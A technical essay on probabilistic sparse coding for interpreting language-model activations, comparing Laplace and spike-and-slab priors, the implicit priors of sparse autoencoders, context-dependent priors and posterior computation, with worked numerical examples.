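# Probabilistic sparse coding for interpretability: Laplace priors, spike-and-slab priors and uncertainty about which features are active

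## Sparse coding, sparse autoencoders and the question of which features are active

Sparse coding describes data as the sum of a few elements from a large set. Neuroscientists developed it in the 1990s to explain how the visual cortex represents images. Interpretability researchers now use a fast version of it to study language models.

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector, the list of numbers a network holds at one layer while it processes one token (a word or a piece of a word). It does this using a dictionary of features, each a direction in the space of possible activation vectors. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a concept that a person would recognise. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples: a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to sycophantic praise, and one in OpenAI's GPT-4 that responds to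 remarks about people having flaws.

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each token, it gives each active feature a strength and sets all the others to exactly zero. The output doesn't show when it is uncertain whether a feature is active. Sparse coding also has a probabilistic form, which gives each feature a probability of being active. It is an open question whether these probabilities would make claims about AI models better founded.

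### The model

Both forms start from the same assumption about where an activation vector comes from:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, a list of $M$ numbers. The dictionary $D$ is an $M \times N$ matrix, and each column $d_i$ is one feature, usually scaled to length one. The sparse code $z$ is a list of $N$ strengths, nearly all of them zero. Multiplying $D$ by $z$ adds up the columns, each weighted by its strength. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise, the part of $x$ that $Dz$ doesn't account for, which most authors treat as small Gaussian errors. SAEs also add a constant vector, which changes nothing important. The features with nonzero strengths form the active set.

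Researchers see only $x$. They have to learn $D$ from many examples, and then work out a new $z$ for each input.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested whether the vectors in an image-recognition network combine by addition. The network's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball summed to nearly its vector for a picture containing both. The same was true of real photographs of a dog and a cat. Adding the raw pixels didn't work, so the additivity is a property of the network's representation. Klindt and colleagues also point out that if you add up "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", you can't tell from the sum which shape was blue.

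### Edges from photographs

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow, as *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) recounts, proposed that sensory neurons represent the world accurately while keeping as few of them active as possible. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned that idea into an algorithm and ran it on photographs. Their algorithm minimises a cost with two parts:

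$$\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(z_i/\sigma)$$

The first part is the squared error between the image patch and its reconstruction. The second part penalizes activity, and the penalty is smaller when the activity is concentrated in a few strengths than when it is spread over many. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, and $\sigma$ sets the scale of the strengths. Olshausen and Field tried several shapes for $S$, including $\log(1+u^2)$ and the absolute value $|u|$, and got similar results with all of them.

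The data were 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. For each patch, the algorithm held the dictionary fixed and adjusted the strengths until the cost nearly stopped falling. After every 100 patches, it adjusted the dictionary slightly to reduce the remaining error. The dictionary settled after about 400,000 patches, and most of its 192 elements looked like short edges, each confined to one part of the patch, tilted at some angle, and tuned to coarse or fine detail. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to patterns of this kind. Principal components analysis, the standard method of the time, looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance. Its patterns extend across the whole patch, and most don't resemble those that any known cell responds to.

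Olshausen and Field's result became famous because their algorithm learned edges without having them built in. They also tested it on artificial images made from parts they had chosen, and it recovered those parts even when they overlapped. This test matters more for the question of which features are active, because the true parts of a photograph are unknown and can't be used to check the algorithm's answer.

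Olshausen and Field (2004), in *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*, list four possible advantages of sparse codes for the brain. Sparse codes could let associative memory store more, make the structure in natural signals explicit, be easier for later stages of processing to read out, and use less energy.

The 1996 dictionary had 192 elements for 256 pixels, although the method allowed for more elements than pixels. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) took up that larger case, in which elements must overlap and each code uses only the elements needed. Olshausen and Field also remarked that the penalty on activity can be read as the negative logarithm of a prior probability, meaning how likely each strength is before anyone looks at the image. The absolute-value penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior. A spike-and-slab prior, unlike a Laplace prior, gives nonzero probability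 to a strength of exactly zero. Although this probabilistic reading was there from the start, the algorithm returned only one best code per patch.

### Why features overlap

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

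Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it stored extra features by no longer keeping them all at right angles. This causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active together, so the benefit of storing more of them often outweighs the interference. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is unclear how far results from toy networks apply to real ones.

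A space of $M$ dimensions has room for at most $M$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a dictionary with more than $M$ features must contain some that overlap. Current dictionaries are far larger than that. Bricken and colleagues went up to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.

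The simplest way to ask whether feature $i$ is present is to project $x$ onto it, that is, to measure how far $x$ points in the direction $d_i$. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, write out what this gives when there is no noise and the dictionary is exactly right:

$$d_i \cdot x = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j$$

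The score is the feature's own strength plus a leak from every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap.

Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$, and only the first is active, with strength 2, so that $x = (2, 0)$. The features' scores, which are their dot products with $x$, are 2, 1.6 and 0. Feature 2 scores 1.6 even though it is inactive, because its direction overlaps with that of feature 1.

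A cutoff at 1.7 would fix that case, but it would miss feature 2 whenever it really was active alone with strength 1.5. For some inputs, no cutoff is reliable. The vector $(1.6, 1.2)$ equals both $2d_2$ and $1.6d_1 + 1.2d_3$, so two codes with no active feature in common reconstruct it perfectly. A preference for sparse codes favours the first, but it assumes that inputs usually come from fewer active features, and the vector alone is not enough to determine which code is correct.

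Real activation vectors may not often pose this problem. Klindt and colleagues summarise a result from compressed sensing: a code with $K$ active features out of $N$ is recoverable with high probability once the number of dimensions exceeds roughly $K \log(N/K)$, up to a constant. For 64 active features out of 16 million, that is about 800 dimensions times the constant, which is plausible for a large model. But the guarantee assumes that the dictionary is already known and that the best code is searched for. SAEs do not attempt this search, which Bricken and colleagues note is NP-hard when done exactly, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case.

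### How a sparse autoencoder picks the active set

An SAE's encoder computes a score for every feature in one pass, $a = W(x - b) + c$, where $W$ is a learned matrix and $b$ and $c$ are learned vectors. It then applies a rule that sets most of the scores to zero, which gives $z$. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector as $Dz + b$. Training adjusts both so that the rebuilt vector is close to the original while few features are active.

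Bricken and colleagues tried classical sparse coding methods, which search for a new code for each input, but chose the one-pass encoder instead. They did so partly because of scale, since they trained on 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that a strong search might recover features that the language model itself cannot extract from its activations. This second reason has some merit as an argument against better inference itself. Distinguishing two codes that the network cannot distinguish tells a researcher something about the activation vector, but perhaps nothing about the network.

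Three rules for choosing the active set are in common use.

- **ReLU** sets negative scores to zero and counts any positive score as on. Bricken and colleagues paired it with a penalty on the total strength.
- **TopK**, which Gao and colleagues brought to large SAEs, keeps the $k$ highest scores and zeroes the rest.
- **JumpReLU** gives each feature its own learned threshold, zeroes any score below it and passes higher scores through unchanged.

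*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs because ReLU lets through the small positive scores that absent features often get. Lowering all of a feature's scores removes these false positives, but it also understates the feature's strength when it is present. JumpReLU instead sets scores below a threshold to zero and leaves higher scores unchanged.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues train with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for every active feature. By their formula, the gradient is zero when dropping a borderline feature would increase the reconstruction error, on average, by exactly $\lambda$. A feature above the threshold is therefore one that improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty, which doesn't imply that the feature is probably present. Raising $\lambda$ makes fewer features active, even though the language model is unchanged.

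TopK is similarly arbitrary. As *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out, it activates the same number of features however much or little information the activation vector contains; the BatchTopK variant lets the number differ between inputs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained a TopK autoencoder on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 64 active features per token, then replaced TopK with a JumpReLU rule so that each feature could be computed without computing all the others. The rule used one shared threshold, set so that 64 features were active per token on average. The same encoder weights can therefore yield different active sets for the same token, depending on which rule is used.

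Most released tools still use on/off rules. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, published JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. However, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has deprioritised fundamental research on such tools.

### What a probability would mean

Vafaii and colleagues use the example of a wet lawn, which is easier to follow with some invented numbers. Suppose it rains on 30% of nights and the sprinkler runs on 20%, the two are independent, and nothing else wets the grass. A wet lawn then has three possible explanations, with probabilities rounded to the nearest percent: rain alone (55%), the sprinkler alone (32%) and both (14%). These explanations and their probabilities make up the **posterior**. The explanations that include rain total 68%, and those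 that include the sprinkler total 45%. These totals correspond to **activation probabilities**, which needn't sum to 100% because both causes can be at work.

Then you notice that the roof, which the sprinkler can't reach, is wet too. Rain becomes certain, and the probability that the sprinkler was on falls back to 20%. You saw no direct evidence against the sprinkler, but rain already accounts for the wet grass. Statisticians call this effect explaining away.

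For a language model the wet lawn is the activation vector, and rain and sprinkler are two overlapping features. Bayes' rule gives the posterior over codes,

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid z)\, p(z)}{p(x)}$$

where $p(z)$ is the prior and $p(x \mid z)$ comes from the noise model. The activation probability of feature $i$ is $p(z_i \neq 0 \mid x)$: the total posterior probability of all codes in which that feature is on. An exact calculation has to consider every possible active set, and there are $2^N$ of them, about a million for 20 features. Nor is there a general shortcut through the usual encoder. Vafaii and colleagues proved, for a simple version of the model with on/off strengths, that no function of a single fixed projection can give the exact probability for a feature that partly overlaps another.

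**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Someone who says there is a 68% chance it rained whenever the lawn is wet in the morning is calibrated if it rained on about 68% of those mornings. Calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every day without looking at the lawn is also calibrated, but their answer doesn't help you tell which days it rained.

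An estimate that a feature is 70% likely to be active on a certain token depends on an estimated dictionary, prior and noise level, and on an approximation to a sum too large to compute in full. A researcher could check such estimates by collecting many cases assigned 70% and counting how often the feature was actually active. This is possible with artificial data, such as Olshausen and Field's test images, because the researcher knows which features are active. In a real language model, researchers have no independent way to know this, and Bricken and colleagues decline to say whether models are truly made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

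A feature can also differ from the concept used to label it. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" scored well on an automated test, though it was far too broad. Even if 70% were the correct probability that this feature is active, it would be the wrong probability that the concept in its label is present.

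The most likely user of these probabilities is someone monitoring a model for signs of trouble, a use that Bricken and colleagues had in mind for features from the beginning. Suppose a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Then it is worth investigating whenever the probability exceeds 10%, and a team that weighs the two errors differently can apply a different threshold to the same probabilities. An on/off list already has a threshold built in, determined by a value of $\lambda$ or $k$ that was chosen for reconstruction. Someone with plenty of labelled examples could avoid this problem by fitting a classifier to the raw scores, without any theory of sparse codes. The probabilities would matter most where labels are scarce, which is also where they are hardest to check. It remains an open question what would justify saying that a feature in a real model is "70% likely to be on",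 and whose decisions that information would improve.

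## Choosing a prior: Laplace, spike-and-slab and the priors hidden in current sparse autoencoders

Computing the probability that a feature is active requires a prior, which specifies how often features are active and how strong they are when active. Two reasonable priors can give very different probabilities for the same activation vector. People who train SAEs rarely state a prior, but the penalties they use usually correspond to one.

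### How a Laplace prior produces the L1 penalty

Under a Laplace prior, each strength has the density

$$p(z_i) = \frac{1}{2b}\, e^{-|z_i|/b}$$

which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale $b$ is the average size of a strength, ignoring its sign. Suppose the strengths are independent and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, so the negative logarithm of the posterior is a sum:

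$$-\log p(z \mid x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Dz\|^2 + \frac{1}{b}\sum_i |z_i| + \text{constant}$$

The MAP estimate is the code that makes this sum smallest. Multiplying everything by $2\sigma^2$ doesn't change which code that is, and it leaves

$$\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{2\sigma^2}{b}$$

This is Olshausen and Field's cost with the absolute-value penalty, which machine-learning researchers call the L1 penalty. Statisticians call the whole problem the lasso. $\lambda$ fixes only the ratio of the noise variance to the scale, so tuning it for good reconstruction doesn't determine how noisy the data are or how strong the features are.

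With a single feature, the strength at the minimum is the feature's score, $d \cdot x$, moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or exactly zero if the score was already closer to zero than that. The penalty therefore removes weak features and understates the strength of every feature that survives. Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery*, object that there is little reason to tie these two effects together. A model with rare but strong features needs heavy pruning and light shrinkage, and one value of $\lambda$ can't provide both.

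### Why the zeros disappear from the posterior

With a Laplace prior, only the MAP estimate contains exact zeros. The prior is continuous, so it gives the value zero a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Taken literally, the posterior makes every feature active on every token with probability 100%. Mohamed, Heller and Ghahramani (2011), in *Bayesian and L1 Approaches for Sparse Unsupervised Learning*, call codes like this, with most strengths close to zero but none exactly zero, weakly sparse. *A Bayesian Lasso based Sparse Learning Model* (2019) draws the same conclusion about regression, where the full Laplace posterior does not select variables.

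If a feature counts as inactive whenever its strength is within some small distance of zero, the answer depends on that distance, and the Laplace prior still has the wrong shape. For 90% of strengths to lie within 0.05 of zero, the Laplace scale must be about 0.022, which gives a strength above 1 a probability of about $10^{-20}$. A scale large enough to allow strong features also makes nearly all features moderately strong.

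Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2014), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, proved that this conflict ruins the posterior even where the MAP estimate works well. They took the easiest case, in which the features are perpendicular, each strength is observed once with noise, and every true strength is zero. With the usual choice of $\lambda$, the Laplace posterior puts almost no probability near the true code as the number of strengths grows, because the small errors in each strength add up. They therefore call the full posterior "useless for uncertainty quantification".

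L1 seems to work so well in practice because its penalty has a sharp corner at zero, which pushes weak strengths to exactly zero. The reason is apparently not that real strengths follow a Laplace distribution, since Laplace-distributed codes aren't very sparse. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, generated data with Laplace-distributed strengths and found settings in which ordinary least squares, which imposes no sparsity, almost surely beats a sparse method that knows in advance which strengths to keep.

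### The spike-and-slab prior

The obvious repair is to give zero some probability of its own. Statisticians Mitchell and Beauchamp did this in 1988, for choosing variables in regression. A spike-and-slab prior makes two separate decisions about each feature:

$$s_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\pi_i), \qquad w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \tau_i^2), \qquad z_i = s_i w_i$$

The switch $s_i$ is 1 with probability $\pi_i$, the feature's prior activity, and 0 otherwise. If the switch is 1, the strength comes from the slab, here a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\tau_i^2$. If it is 0, the strength is exactly zero, and this probability mass at zero is the spike. *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (Sheikh, Shelton and Lücke, 2012) compares the model to a piano, where each key is either pressed or not, and a pressed key can be loud or soft.

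The slab doesn't have to be Gaussian. According to the online reference Bayesian Statistics, Mitchell and Beauchamp's slab was flat, and a 1993 variant replaced the spike with a very narrow Gaussian to make computation easier. *Encoding Domain Knowledge in Multi-view Latent Variable Models* (2022) lists later priors designed for the same reason, including the spike-and-slab lasso, which combines a narrow Laplace distribution with a wide one, and the horseshoe, a single smooth density that approximates both parts. None of these smooth versions can produce an exact zero. In the two-part versions, though, the probability that a strength came from the wide part is still a usable substitute for an activation probability.

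The exact zeros that a spike-and-slab prior allows make inference harder. A Laplace posterior has a single peak, which an optimiser can find. A spike-and-slab posterior can have a separate peak for each plausible set of active features, and Sheikh and colleagues note that the number of peaks grows exponentially with the number of features. A method that finds one peak can miss the others.

Some evidence suggests that spike-and-slab priors are worth the extra computation. Mohamed and colleagues hid 10% of the entries in several datasets and compared how well three approaches predicted them: L1 optimisation, a full posterior under a Laplace prior, and a full posterior under a spike-and-slab prior. On 12 by 12 patches from Olshausen and Field's photographs, the three did about equally well with small dictionaries, but spike-and-slab did much better than the other two with 192 features for 144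 pixels. The Laplace posterior also averages over many codes, so averaging can't explain the whole advantage. On word counts from newsgroup posts, spike-and-slab still did better than L1 when limited to the same computing time, including the time needed to tune L1. However, these datasets were tiny by current standards, and accurate predictions of hidden entries don't show that the activation probabilities are right.

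The better prior may not improve results on other tasks. Goodfellow and colleagues used spike-and-slab features to classify small colour images and reached 78.3% accuracy. Ordinary sparse coding with some extra tuning had reached 78.8%. Each figure had a margin of error of 0.9 points.

### Two features and one ambiguous vector

A small example shows how much results under the two priors can differ. Suppose two features are unit vectors in two dimensions with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and $x$ is the unit vector exactly halfway between them. The noise variance is 0.05, the slab is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and each feature has a prior probability of 0.1 of being active.

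There are four possible active sets, so the posterior is short enough to compute exactly. Once you fix an active set $A$, the activation vector is a sum of Gaussian terms and is therefore Gaussian itself. This gives each active set a score, using the method of Sheikh and colleagues:

$$p(A \mid x) \;\propto\; p(A)\; \mathcal{N}\!\Big(x;\, 0,\; \sigma^2 I + \tau^2 \sum_{i \in A} d_i d_i^\top\Big)$$

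The first factor is the prior probability of the set. The second is the density of $x$ if exactly those features are on, averaged over all the strengths they might have.

| Active set | Prior | Density of $x$ | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.00014 | 0.00012 | 0.4% |
| Feature 1 only | 0.09 | 0.166 | 0.01498 | 47.0% |
| Feature 2 only | 0.09 | 0.166 | 0.01498 | 47.0% |
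| Both | 0.01 | 0.179 | 0.00179 | 5.6% |

With one feature alone, the variance is 1.05 along the feature and 0.05 perpendicular to it. Nine tenths of the squared length of $x$ lies along the feature and one tenth perpendicular to it, so the exponent is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9/1.05 + 0.1/0.05) = -1.43$. Dividing $e^{-1.43}$ by $2\pi\sqrt{1.05 \times 0.05}$ gives a density of 0.166.

Each feature has an activation probability of 52.6%, the sum of its own row and the row for both. A list of activation probabilities, one per feature, can't show the most important fact, that the two features are almost certainly alternatives. If they were independent, both would be active about 28% of the time, but the correct figure is 5.6%.

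With a Laplace prior of scale 1 on the same problem, $\lambda = 0.1$ and the L1 solution turns both features on, each with a strength of 0.50 (it would be 0.53 without the penalty). The spike-and-slab posterior gives this active set a probability of 5.6%. The L1 penalty is proportional to total strength, however many features share it. Total strength is about 1.00 with both features and about 0.90 with one, so using both raises the penalty only slightly, and the better fit easily outweighs the increase.

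The full Laplace posterior does capture some uncertainty. It gives the first feature's strength a standard deviation of about 0.34, because one feature can be stronger if the other is weaker. But the chance that the strength is within 0.01 of zero is about 1%, and within 0.1 about 9%, so the "probability of being inactive" depends on the cutoff.

Each calculation is correct under its own prior. If strengths followed a Laplace distribution, both features would always be on and L1 would have the right active set. The example also uses a deliberately ambiguous vector. If $x$ points along feature 1, the spike-and-slab posterior gives probabilities of 96.7% for feature 1 and 6.6% for feature 2, and L1 likewise turns on only feature 1. The prior matters most for ambiguous vectors, which are also where an activation probability would add information to an on/off list.

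### The priors hidden in current SAEs

You can run the derivation of the L1 penalty backwards. Take the penalty in an SAE's training objective, treat it as the negative logarithm of a prior, and work out which prior it implies. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) does this for the four common types of SAE.

| SAE | Number of active features | Which features are active | Strengths of active features |
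|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | No exact zeros | All | Independent Laplace |
| TopK | Exactly $k$ | Every set of $k$ equally likely | Uniform |
| BatchTopK | Varies, with average $k$ | Every set of that size equally likely | Uniform |
| JumpReLU | Varies freely | Every set of that size equally likely | Uniform |

A ReLU code can't be negative, so its prior is strictly an exponential, the positive half of a Laplace distribution. The last three rows are crude spike-and-slab priors with a flat slab. They assign the same probability of being on to a feature for a common punctuation mark and a feature for a rare disease, and they don't allow for features that tend to appear together. For the ambiguous vector above, a TopK rule with $k = 1$ would have to break a tie and keep one feature, while $k = 2$ would keep both.

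It's tempting to conclude that these SAEs already contain a spike-and-slab model, and that someone only has to read the probabilities off. But the penalty doesn't contain enough information. Suppose the slab is uniform between 0 and $\kappa$. Then the prior charges each active feature

$$\log \frac{(1-\pi)\,\kappa}{\pi}$$

A prior activity of 10% with strengths up to 1 gives a penalty of $\log 9$ for each active feature, and so does a prior activity of 1% with strengths up to 1/11. We therefore can't tell these two priors apart from a JumpReLU penalty, although one makes features active ten times as often as the other. The noise variance adds another unknown, as it did for L1.

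Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, reach the same objectives by starting instead from a topic model, which describes a document as a mixture of themes that each make some words more likely. Their version describes an embedding, a vector that summarises a whole text or image, as built from a random number of contributions. Each contribution belongs to one theme, points in roughly that theme's direction, and has a strength drawn from a Gamma distribution.

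The L1 objective comes from a limit in which the number of contributions grows while each one shrinks, so that their total stays finite. In this limit, the total strength also follows a Gamma distribution, and the shares of the themes follow a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution for proportions. With the simplest settings, the total has an exponential prior and all divisions among the themes are equally likely. The negative log posterior is then the squared error plus a constant times the total strength, which is the L1 objective.

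If the number of contributions stays finite, a theme with $\rho$ expected contributions receives none with probability $e^{-\rho}$, so its strength has a spike at exactly zero and a smooth slab above it. For example, a theme with 0.105 expected contributions has a 10% prior probability of being active. Finding the most probable code under this prior would require searching all possible sets of active themes. Girrbach and Akata interpret TopK as a shortcut that fixes the number of active themes in advance and uses the encoder to select them.

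The two derivations reach the same L1 penalty from different priors. With independent exponential strengths, the expected total strength grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, while in the topic model it doesn't depend on dictionary size. Both give L1 because the location of a posterior's peak depends on which quantities you use to describe the code, and one derivation uses strengths while the other uses a total with shares. I would therefore be wary of treating an SAE's objective as proof of what its features are. Girrbach and Akata infer that features are themes rather than ways to steer a model. That may be true, and their features do make coherent topics, but the derivation shows only that the objective is compatible with this interpretation.

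Both papers also set aside the one-pass encoder, whose output may not be the most probable code under the implied prior.

### Tokens and patches are not independent

Each prior discussed so far covers a single activation vector. An SAE's loss sums the penalties over tokens, which corresponds to multiplying their priors, so the implied prior treats each token's code as independent of its neighbours. Lubana and colleagues argue that this independence assumption is false for language.

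They measured activations from two language models on ordinary text. Projecting a token's vector onto the vectors of the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of its variance. So many vectors would explain some of the variance by chance, so they also plotted a baseline. They then estimated the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors at a given position vary. It rose steadily through a passage but stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics did not change with position. This suggests that later tokens need more features than earlier ones, which a fixed $k$ doesn't allow for.

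Lubana and colleagues also proved that if activation vectors vary locally in more than $k$ directions and the SAE still reconstructs them well, its active set must change between vectors that are very close together. Some differences between active sets would then arise because $k$ is too low, not because what the network represents has changed.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into two parts. An attention layer predicts the first part from earlier tokens, and a sparse code describes what is left. The method assumes only that the leftover part is independent over time, and Lubana and colleagues concede that even this may be false. They trained it on a billion token activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B and compared it with ordinary SAEs. Reconstruction barely changed, with a normalised error on web text of 0.139, the same as for BatchTopK. But the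 codes captured more of the context. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens within one event and different across events. It also grouped words correctly in sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. Ordinary SAE codes mostly followed the identity of individual words.

I find the evidence against independence more convincing than the evidence for this replacement. The tests favor methods that are sensitive to context, and only the new method's encoder uses context. The predictable part also isn't sparse, so it's less clear what an active set would mean for it.

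*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) points out that shuffling an image's patches together with their codes leaves the ordinary SAE loss unchanged. Yet in the vision model DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its activation vector better than the same number of random patches from the same image. The paper's Spatial-SAE gives each patch a smooth code, which should agree with its neighbours' smooth codes, and a local code, which should differ from their local codes.

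Mencattini and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true codes. Spatial-SAE identified the active features more accurately than matched TopK and BatchTopK SAEs in every comparison, and more accurately than ReLU SAEs in 85% of comparisons. It reconstructed the data worse than all three every time. It did better than JumpReLU on both measures. They built the data from smooth regions and local details, which favours a method designed to find them, though they didn't draw the data from their own prior. Part of the gain also comes from having two codes, though the accuracy score (F1) fell by up to 6.9 percentage points when they kept both codes and switched off only the spatial penalty.

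Real DINOv2 activations have no true codes, so features were compared with human-drawn labels for objects and regions. The score of the best TopK feature for each label rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the score of a classifier trained on that label. Reconstruction worsened mainly in fine detail.

Toy experiments with correlated features offer weaker support. Replacing the L1 penalty with a Gaussian prior cut the reconstruction error by 20% to 30%, but it used more features (for instance, 14 of 32 instead of 10), which usually lowers the error anyway. A Gaussian prior also has no spike, so it can't give activation probabilities without a cutoff.

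None of these methods gives a probability for each feature, so nobody has shown that a structured prior improves calibration, but there is good reason to expect that it could. In the ambiguous vector example, if feature 1 was clearly active on the previous token, its prior probability of being active on this one might rise from 10% to 60%. Its activation probability then becomes 93.7%, and feature 2's falls to 16.2%. The vector is unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from context, which an SAE that treats tokens separately cannot use.

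### Setting the activity and the slab

In the two-feature example I simply chose the settings. Here is what happens to the same vector under other choices.

| Prior activity | Slab variance | Noise variance | Each feature alone | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 47.0% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.05 | 47.7% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 32.5% | 34.9% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 22.1% | 7.1% | 48.6% |
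| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 40.0% | 0.05% | 19.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 19.3% | 61.4% | 0.0% |

For activity, Castillo and colleagues recommend a prior under which each additional active feature makes a code less likely by a factor that grows with the size of the dictionary. One way to get this is to treat the activity as unknown and give it a prior concentrated near zero. They proved that, with such a prior, the posterior finds the correct active set and its spread fairly measures the remaining uncertainty. The guarantee requires a known dictionary, strengths large enough to detect, and limited overlap between features. Under the simplest of their overlap conditions, the largest cosine between two features must be below roughly one divided by the number of active features. A cosine of 0.8 is far above that limit, though weaker conditions can also suffice.

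Their recommended prior expects fewer than one active feature in total, which would be odd for a language model. It suits a statistician with one dataset and one unknown code, but interpretability researchers have billions of activation vectors and can use them to estimate how often features are active. Sheikh and colleagues do this iteratively. They compute the posterior for every input, then set each feature's prior probability of being active to its average posterior probability, and set the slab's mean and variance to match the inferred strengths. This allows common and rare features to have different priors.

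The same averaging can show that a guessed prior activity is wrong. If the model is right, a feature's average activation probability over many inputs equals its prior activity. If someone fixes the prior activity at 10% and finds an average of 3%, they set it too high. This check doesn't work on a prior fitted by the loop, because the loop forces the two numbers to agree.

The width of the slab is easier to get wrong. A very wide slab shifts the posterior towards inactivity, even though it seems like a cautious choice when you don't know how strong features are. It spreads its probability over enormous strengths, leaving little for the strengths that actually occur. In the table, a slab variance of 10,000 raises the probability of "neither" from 0.4% to 20%.

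A slab that is too narrow makes ordinary features look like noise, and it can also make a strong feature's neighbours look active. Suppose $x$ is exactly ten times feature 1 and the slab variance is 1. A strength of 10 is so unlikely under this slab that the posterior attributes part of $x$ to the overlapping feature 2, which gets an activation probability of 50% although it contributed nothing. With a slab variance of 100, that probability falls to 0.4%. If strong activations regularly seem to switch on a feature's near neighbours, the slab may be too narrow. *Needles and Straw in a Haystack* (2012) recommends slabs with heavier tails than a Laplace distribution, and a Gaussian has lighter tails than a Laplace.

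The last row of the table reduces the noise variance from 0.05 to 0.01 while keeping the activity and the slab fixed. This raises the probability that both features are on from 6% to 61%, because a single feature no longer explains $x$ closely enough. SAE users never have to choose a noise variance. The obvious estimate is the size of an SAE's reconstruction error, but that error also includes features missing from the dictionary, which don't behave like random noise.

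## Computing the posterior for one input

Given the dictionary, the prior and the noise level, Bayes' rule determines the probability that each feature is active. Calculating these probabilities exactly takes too much computation for a large dictionary, so researchers use approximations. Some approximations produce probabilities very close to 0 or 1 for features whose exact posterior probabilities are intermediate.

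### The sum over active sets

The strengths cause little trouble, because the formula behind the two-feature table averages over them when it scores an active set. The activation probability of feature $i$ is then the total score of the active sets that contain it, divided by the total score of all active sets:

$$p(s_i = 1 \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{A \ni i} p(A, x)}{\sum_{A} p(A, x)}$$

With 300 features there are already more active sets than atoms in the observable universe.

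The sum is necessary because features overlap. Expanding the squared error gives a term proportional to $z_i z_j (d_i \cdot d_j)$ for each pair of features. If all the features were perpendicular to each other, these terms would vanish and you could decide whether each feature is active separately, with $N$ two-way comparisons instead of $2^N$ scores. But they can't all be perpendicular when the dictionary has more features than dimensions.

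### Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling draws active sets at random instead of summing over them. It goes through the features one at a time, redrawing each one's switch and strength from their exact distribution given the input and the rest of the code. After many sweeps through the dictionary, the fraction of sweeps in which a feature was on estimates its activation probability.

Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla (2011), in *Spike and Slab Variational Inference for Multi-Task and Multiple Kernel Learning*, draw the switch and the strength together. Let $r_i = x - \sum_{j \neq i} z_j d_j$ be what the other features leave unexplained. For features of length one and a slab with mean zero, the formula in their supplement amounts to

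$$\log \frac{p(s_i = 1)}{p(s_i = 0)} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{v}{\tau^2} + \frac{m_i^2}{2v}$$

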